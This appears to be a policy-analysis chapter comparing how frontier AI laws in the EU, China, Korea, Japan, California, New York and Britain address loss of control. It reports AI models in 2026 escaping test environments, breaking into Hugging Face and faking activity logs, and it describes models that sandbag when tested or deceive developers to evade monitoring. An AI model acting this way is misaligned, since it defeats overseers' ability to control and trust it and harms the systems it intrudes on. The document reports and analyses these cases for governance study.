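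Loss of control gets more attention in this chapter than in any company promise of the period. Samwald and colleagues define it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and they list misalignment, deception and power-seeking among its possible causes. Their definition of deception includes a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately performs badly. They also count AI models among the "insiders" who might steal a company's secrets. Bengio, who had told the Senate in 2023 that alignment was unsolved, chaired one of the groups that wrote the chapter.

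The chapter treats the problem as still unsolved. It describes finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and its examples of safeguards include a technique that gives strong numerical guarantees about how a model will behave. No developer has such a technique for a frontier model.

The procedure has two weaknesses that matter for alignment. First, developers define their own risk tiers, as they did under the Seoul commitments. Second, the tiers must be based on what a model can do, but considering what it tends to do is optional. A company could therefore decide that its model poses an acceptable risk of loss of control because the model isn't capable enough to escape, without establishing whether it would try. That argument was reasonable in 2025, but it becomes weaker as models become more capable.

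The AI Office also has little time to object before a release. The developer doesn't need its approval, and the full report can arrive on the day the model goes on sale. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, most of the report can come up to 15 working days later. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, a public authority sees the unredacted documents, can ask for more and can punish a developer that breaks the law.

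### Who refused to sign

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duties behind it and find another adequate way of showing the Commission that it complies. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

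On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced that about 26 companies were among the first signatories, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) pointed out that companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get. Meta refused the whole Code, which it said would restrict innovation.

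Meta signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and Trump's Accord, none of which was enforced by a regulator. Its refusal to sign the Code is some evidence that companies expected the Code to constrain them more than those promises did. The refusal is weak evidence that Meta objected to testing for loss of control, because the Code also covers copyright and documentation, which xAI objected to while accepting the safety chapter.

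### Fines, dates and the first inquiry

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties. The AI Office received information from developers and held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how to assess and reduce risks.

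The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. *Article 92* lets it request access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code. Draft procedural rules would also let it inspect the model's weights and the computers that run it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can require safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern, and it can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

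The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a request to recall one.

The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

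It still had not done so by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Stanciuc explains that they have doubts because both companies' incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

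The Commission can point out that the research exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so a developer that tests a model it already sells may not be able to rely on it. Article 55 also refers explicitly to risks from development. The Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal uses, such as a process essential to providing a service to other people, as placing a model on the market. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But if every laboratory accident counted as such a failure, the research exemption would mean very little, and a court might well refuse to read the Act that way.

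The EU's AI Act adapts European product-safety law, in which a manufacturer's duties centre on the moment it puts a product on the market. This suits products such as toasters, which cannot hurt the public before they are sold. But a model that pursues unintended goals could do harm from inside the company that is still training it, as the incidents of 2026 showed on a small scale. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for risk management throughout a model's life but emphasises evaluation before the first release, which may be too late to address misalignment.

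### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. The Omnibus mainly delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that their deadlines are now in 2027 and 2028. The Omnibus also banned some further uses of AI.

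The Omnibus left the main duties for frontier models unchanged. The Commission's online version of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and the articles on the compute threshold, the power to recall models and fines are unmarked. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office now has sole responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same company developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as with a chatbot that a frontier developer builds on its own model.

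The European Commission justified the delay by saying that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems, chiefly that technical standards were late. Companies could not easily comply with rules on recruitment software until they knew what the standards required. Changing a timetable in response to such problems is close to what Lindblom recommended, although the companies that gained from the delay had also lobbied for it.

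The frontier duties also lacked settled standards, and the science behind them was much less mature. The EU still kept them on schedule because the Code of Practice gave developers a provisional procedure to follow. If governments most neglected the problems that people knew least about solving, the EU would have delayed the frontier duties first.

### A large step in small stages?

The AI Act's frontier chapter is a large step by the definitions used here. It created binding duties that no developer of general-purpose models had faced before, and a power to take such models off the market. The chapter resembles product-safety law, and European authorities have recalled dangerous products for decades, so it is less of a departure than it first appears. But those authorities had never asked manufacturers to assess whether a product might deceive its testers.

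The AI Act would also be hard to undo. The Commission was able to withdraw its proposed AI liability directive in 2025 because it had never become law, but any change to the core of the AI Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows that even the Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force.

The Act and the Code come closer to addressing alignment than any other binding measure of 2023–2025, since developers have to test for loss of control and reduce the risk. The weakest result is on information. The AI Office has received frameworks, reports and notifications for more than a year, but no public decision about a frontier model has relied on them. The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may produce the first such decision.

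An incrementalist could reply that the EU passed a large law but carried it out in small stages, and much of the record supports this. The duties took effect a year before enforcement began, older models got two extra years, and the Code was voluntary. When the enforcement powers arrived, the Commission announced that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because it would use them only where dialogue was not enough. Even the first inquiry began with polite requests for information.

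The stages were not incremental steps, though, because nobody chose each one after seeing how the previous one had worked. The EU's legislators settled the rules and their dates in 2024, and enforcement would have begun in August 2026 whether the first year had gone well or badly.

The incremental description fits the Commission's own decisions better. Without new legislation, the Commission can change the compute threshold, approve a revised Code, and choose between talking to a developer and fining it, and it can adjust these choices with experience. But it can do so only because legislators had already taken the large step of passing the law, and developers take part in the dialogues knowing that the Commission could fine them. The incremental description therefore applies to how officials have used the law so far, but not to the law itself.

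The record could still come to support the argument. If the AI Office never goes beyond dialogue, even after models have broken into other companies' systems, the Act will have worked in practice like a reporting duty, despite its strict text.

### China

China acted earlier than the EU. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must respect "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination, use training data from lawful sources and protect users' personal information.

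A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice this works much like a licence for public chatbots. A February 2024 technical document from the national committee for cybersecurity standards describes the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, most of which involve political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of individual rights. Testers sample 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

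Chinese officials can therefore keep a chatbot from the public until they are satisfied with it, a power the EU lacks. They use this power mainly to control content. The assessment would not reveal a model that answered every question about politics and discrimination acceptably while pursuing goals its developer never intended. The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer their models to the public, so they would not cover a model escaping during an internal test.

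Loss of control does appear in non-binding documents. The February 2024 document advises providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, but sets no test for this. In September 2024 the standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes the danger that AI might gather outside resources, replicate itself and try to take control from humans. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions offer guidance to developers and officials and carry no penalties.

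In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, also signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance with close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support research on frontier safety. These commitments resemble the White House list of 2023 more than the Seoul commitments, because the companies did not promise to publish thresholds at which they would stop developing a model, a promise Zhipu had made in Seoul and broken.

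The Interim Measures were a fairly small departure, since China already had rules on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated "deepfakes", with similar filing duties. They are also easy to revise, because agencies issued them without a vote in the legislature and called them "interim" from the start. The filings gave officials detailed information about the services, and the standards committee's document became a formal national standard in 2025. China was visibly adjusting its rules, but the binding ones dealt with content. On alignment, it moved from a sentence of advice in 2024 to a stated principle in 2025, and neither obliges a developer to do anything.

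### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it promotes the AI industry or regulates particular uses, such as health care and lending. One article requires developers of the most computation-heavy systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

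The legislators left the compute threshold to a government decree, which set it at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's executive order. Few models, if any, exceeded it when the Act took effect. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the earliest possible fine was in January 2027.

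The article refers to risks in general without mentioning loss of control. Developers would have to consider it under any sensible reading of "risks throughout the life cycle", but the statute, unlike the European Code, does not require them to test whether a model deceives people or resists being shut down.

Like the EU's Act, the South Korean Act imposes a binding statutory duty that only the legislature can repeal. But its effects are much closer to those of a small step, because the government can change the threshold by decree, the penalty is tiny, and the duty covers hardly anyone yet. The Act could still produce useful information if more models cross the threshold and the ministry studies what it receives. By the end of 2026, it was too early to say whether later decisions would draw on those submissions.

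### Japan

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law on AI research, development and use. Its main purpose is to promote AI, and it set up a strategic headquarters under the prime minister to write a national plan. Companies must try to cooperate with the government's measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give guidance and advice, but the law does not let it impose fines or stop a release.

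Japan's law mentions the dangers of crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, which are all misuse or ordinary harm. It has no compute threshold, no duty to test and no provision on loss of control. Japan's safety institute, founded in February 2024, publishes guidance on evaluating models, but the law does not oblige developers to follow it.

For alignment, the Japanese law is symbolic, because it changes neither what developers must do about unintended goals nor what the state knows about them. For other harms, it could become a small step, because it departs little from Japan's earlier reliance on voluntary guidelines and an investigation into an actual case might give officials a reason to ask parliament for stronger powers.

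## What did California and New York enact after a stricter bill failed?

Congress passed no law for frontier developers between 2023 and 2025, so lasting legal requirements in the United States came from the states. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act. In their final form, both require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

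### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, along with expensive modified versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Critical harm also included equally severe damage by a model that acted with little human oversight, if the act would be a serious crime for a person. The bill therefore covered some kinds of loss of control, although it didn't use that term.

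A developer would have had to follow this procedure:

1. Before training, protect the model from theft, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and publish a protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown.
2. Before release, carry out the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them.
3. Hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
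4. Every year, hire an outside auditor, publish the auditor's report with any necessary redactions, and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive.
5. Report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to cut them off.

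SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care", which they could do without a method for aligning AI or a guarantee that a model was safe. In a signed statement, they would have had to assess the risk that their protocol would fail to prevent critical harm even if they followed it. The bill would still have been a large step, because it combined new binding duties with a new state board and penalties that rose with the cost of training.

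### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Opponents called the dangers speculative. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Newsom did not use that argument when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only law might be justified. He had three main objections:

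- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored how people used a model. A large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions, whether or not it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

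The first objection was partly valid. A state agency would have updated the bill's compute thresholds every year, but the $100 million minimum would still have excluded cheaper models. The second objection applies better to harms such as discrimination than to loss of control, which can happen before a model is in use.

Newsom came closest to citing the lack of a solution when he wrote that "strategies and solutions" for catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving". He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen AI bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He therefore acted readily on better-understood problems and asked for more evidence on the least understood one, which fits the prediction of neglect. But he also commissioned work to supply that evidence.

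### From preventing harm to disclosing risks

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise California on frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They published their report in June 2025.

The experts' approach, which they summarised as "trust, but verify", made gathering evidence the first purpose of a frontier law. Newsom had said that policymakers lacked evidence, and much of it was inside the companies. A law could therefore begin by making companies disclose what they knew, protecting employees who spoke up, and collecting incident reports. Lawmakers could then use this information to decide on stricter rules.

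Senator Scott Wiener already had a narrower bill before the legislature, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025 he added transparency duties for the largest developers, drawing on the experts' recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office promised that the law would boost innovation as well as protect the public.

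The final text of California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them and decides whether to release a model. Companies had promised much the same at Seoul, but California's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

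An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for frameworks and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. A company with lax thresholds could therefore comply by describing them accurately.

In other respects, SB 53 deals with alignment more directly than SB 1047 did. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Frameworks must cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, and large developers must send the state a confidential summary of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. Officials could learn about an unreleased model from these summaries, but SB 53 gives them no power to stop its release. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic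 risk.

### New York's two versions

New York began with a stricter law, the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required developers to describe in detail how they tested whether a model could escape their control.

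Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the condition that legislators would amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, reports that the technology industry had also pressed for changes. The amendment was signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

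The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53 and drops the ban on dangerous releases. Hochul's complaint about specificity was a fair criticism of that ban, since the original version did not say how much risk was "unreasonable". The amendment removed the ban without trying to define the word.

New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to supervise developers. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, a power that California's Office of Emergency Services mostly lacks. Large developers must pay for the office and file an ownership statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state.

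| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, plus costly modified versions | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, plus some models trained to imitate them | Over 10^26 operations |
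| Developers with the main duties | All developers of covered models | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Duties before training | Security, shutdown ability and a safety protocol | None specific to training | None; duties begin before release | A statement of ownership and contacts |
| Ability to shut down | Compulsory | No duty | No duty | No duty |
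| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Published documents | Safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Safety protocol | Safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
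| Special whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | For violations that cause harm or imminent danger, 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Other liability to the state | Damages and court orders | None in the frontier chapter | Court orders | $1,000 for each day that the ownership statement is missing or false, plus any unpaid fees |

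Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists audits and whistleblower protection among the provisions the amendment removed. The text Hochul signed contains neither, so both provisions probably come from an earlier version of the bill.

A first harmful violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing could have led to a $100 million penalty under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. SB 53's fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models must report critical incidents, but face no fine under the law if they don't.

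### SB 53's first year

It is hard to tell how much SB 53 has changed companies' behaviour. The leading American developers had published safety frameworks before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, so the fact that they have frameworks is weak evidence that the law worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

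The first public accusation came within six weeks, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law in connection with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The number of incidents companies have reported is not public either. Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first summary of incidents, which will be anonymised, is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters (2025) pointed out that its transparency rules would not give the public full visibility.

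A much more serious case tested the law in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical incident. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody had died or been hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

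KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. The wording is more open to dispute, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, reported after the hearing that the models had faked parts of their activity logs. The attorney general could argue that this was deception outside the purpose of the test, but would still need to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services later said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

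Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Its definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in that hurt nobody did not raise the risk of mass casualties, but its case would have been harder to make. The RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 used almost the same definition. New York replaced that definition with California's narrower one in March 2026, about four months before the break-in became public.

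Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, publicly called for strengthening SB 53. Officials and legislators had learned of the hack from the companies' public statements, so they got the most important AI safety information of SB 53's first year outside the law's reporting system.

### Federal attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Supporters argued that developers could not work under 50 different sets of rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version but then withdrew her support, and the Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Wiener expanded SB 53 eight days later. If the moratorium had become law, California probably could not have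 enforced the new duties.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed either a court ruling against the laws or an act of Congress overriding them.

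In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to pass such an act. Cooley advised companies to keep complying with both state laws until Congress or the courts intervened. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when Mission Local reported on the summer's incidents. In October, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described growing tension in American AI governance as Newsom considered another round of bills. California was still developing its frontier rules in mid-November, and at the start of December pre-emption was still a proposal.

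SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets the state accept incident reporting under a federal rule instead, if that rule is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The amended RAISE Act includes a similar arrangement for reporting, also limited to federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent.

### Learning from criticism, or dilution under pressure?

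The first sign that California learned from SB 1047 is that Newsom explained why he rejected it, experts then studied the problem, and Wiener built a new bill around their recommendations. The new bill dropped parts of SB 1047 but added quarterly summaries of internal risks and reports on each new model. It also widened a ban on misleading statements, which SB 1047 had limited to statements about a developer's safety protocol. Lindblom's theory favours a law like this, which also requires regular reviews. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, and other officials must summarise incidents and whistleblowers' reports.

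The argument that California diluted its bill rests on what legislators removed after the experts had reported. Earlier versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required yearly outside audits from 2030, required developers to describe their testing "in specific detail", and protected employees generally. The final law has no audits, requires a description of the company's approach, and gives its special protection only to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), criticises the late change to who qualifies for protection.

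SB 53 also leaves two of Newsom's objections unaddressed. It still selects models by the computation used to train them, and its requirements still depend little on where people use a model. By adding a revenue test, it concentrates its main duties on even fewer companies. Newsom had also called adaptability "critical". SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds, but under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature. These features would be hard to explain if the veto message had determined the new bill's contents.

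Both accounts are partly right. The experts' advice explains why SB 53 focused on disclosure and what it added. It does not explain why the bill left out audits, since the "verify" half of that advice meant checking companies' claims. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a meaningful bill that "he would sign", which suggests that the bill was limited by what Newsom would accept. SB 1047 never took effect, so no one had learned from experience that audits or a shutdown duty did not work.

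Newsom moved back towards stricter regulation in 2026. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The first official summaries under SB 53 were not due for more than three months, so he did not wait for the evidence that the law was supposed to supply. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. That month *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Cuéllar, argued that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 would affect AI policy across the United States and abroad.

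## What did governments put off or leave alone?

While California and New York were writing laws for frontier developers, the US Congress passed no frontier-safety statute. Britain's government did not introduce the law on powerful models it had promised in 2024, Canada's AI bill lapsed, and the European Commission withdrew a proposal on liability. Governments paid for some alignment research but spent far more on computing power and cyber defence.

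### Britain's promised law

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes (quoted in IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). Labour won, and Parliament passed the deepfake ban in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the government had still not introduced the binding regulation by December 2026.

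The promise weakened almost at once. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". People in the field expected a draft bill by the end of that year. During 2025, ministers talked of a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which delayed the legislation further. About 20 months after the 2024 speech, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* criticised the government for having published neither a bill nor a consultation. The King's Speech of 2026 did not mention an AI bill, according to IAPP.

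By the autumn, ministers had moved from postponing a bill to arguing against one. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because it lacked the data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, but the law does not ban training. Copyright law also does not stop an American company from training a model in America and selling it in Britain.

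By contrast, Narayan told developers on 12 October not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would look at strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. The government also planned to find ways of identifying and reporting near misses.

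A few days later ministers proposed a new clause for the bill. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refused. The clause could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith complained that ministers had introduced such a broad power late, with little time for debate. If she read the clause correctly, an amendment to a bill about something else could give Britain some of the powers it promised in 2024. But these powers would depend on who used a model, so they might not cover one that escaped while its developer was still testing it. At the end of November the bill had still not become law.

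In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They listed ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain access to a model, a duty to report incidents and a power to halt a release. They praised the AI Security Institute but warned that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee action when the government's assessment of a model differed from the company's.

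Prime Minister Andy Burnham preferred to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" that he wanted countries to accept. The first, that "AI does what we want, and we can tell when it is going wrong", is close to a plain-English definition of alignment, so Burnham was asking governments to agree on a result that no developer yet knew how to guarantee.

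On 5 December the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent testing of advanced models before release. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to require it, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He feared that such a law would lead developers to withhold their models from Britain. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that losing access to frontier models "would be counterproductive" and that no single country could solve the problem by legislation.

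Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The difference was four percentage points, even though the EU has a binding law on frontier models and Britain has none. Some of that difference presumably comes from European rules on privacy and competition. On these figures, Britain would lose some access to models under a testing law, but probably not most of it. Reynolds could reply that Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by staying away.

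### Canada's bill and the European liability proposal

Canada came closer to a general AI law. Its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as software for hiring. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments with separate duties for general-purpose systems. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. The suspension ended all unfinished government bills, including this one.

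Trudeau was dealing with a revolt in his party when the bill died, so its death is not evidence of Canada's position on AI. The next government's actions are better evidence. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said he would emphasize warnings and regulation less and economic benefits more, and would not bring the old bill back in full.

In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement between the European Parliament and the member states. The directive, proposed in September 2022, was meant to help people who were harmed by an AI system but could not show how the system had caused the harm. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed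 that this fault led to the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

The EU still had its product liability directive, which it had revised in 2024 to include software. The revised directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries and damaged property, but it does not cover discrimination, which the withdrawn proposal could have helped victims prove.

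Both measures date from 2022, before the warnings of 2023, and dealt mainly with harms that lawyers already understood. Liability would have given developers a financial reason to take care, but only after somebody had been hurt and could identify who was responsible. Their failure is therefore evidence of a general loss of enthusiasm for AI regulation in early 2025, but only weak evidence that governments avoided alignment in particular.

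### Bills in Congress

In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, two of the senators who had heard in 2023 that alignment was unsolved, introduced a bill about it, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to take part before releasing a model, and to hand over its weights and training data on request. The penalty for breaking the rules would have been at least $1 million a day.

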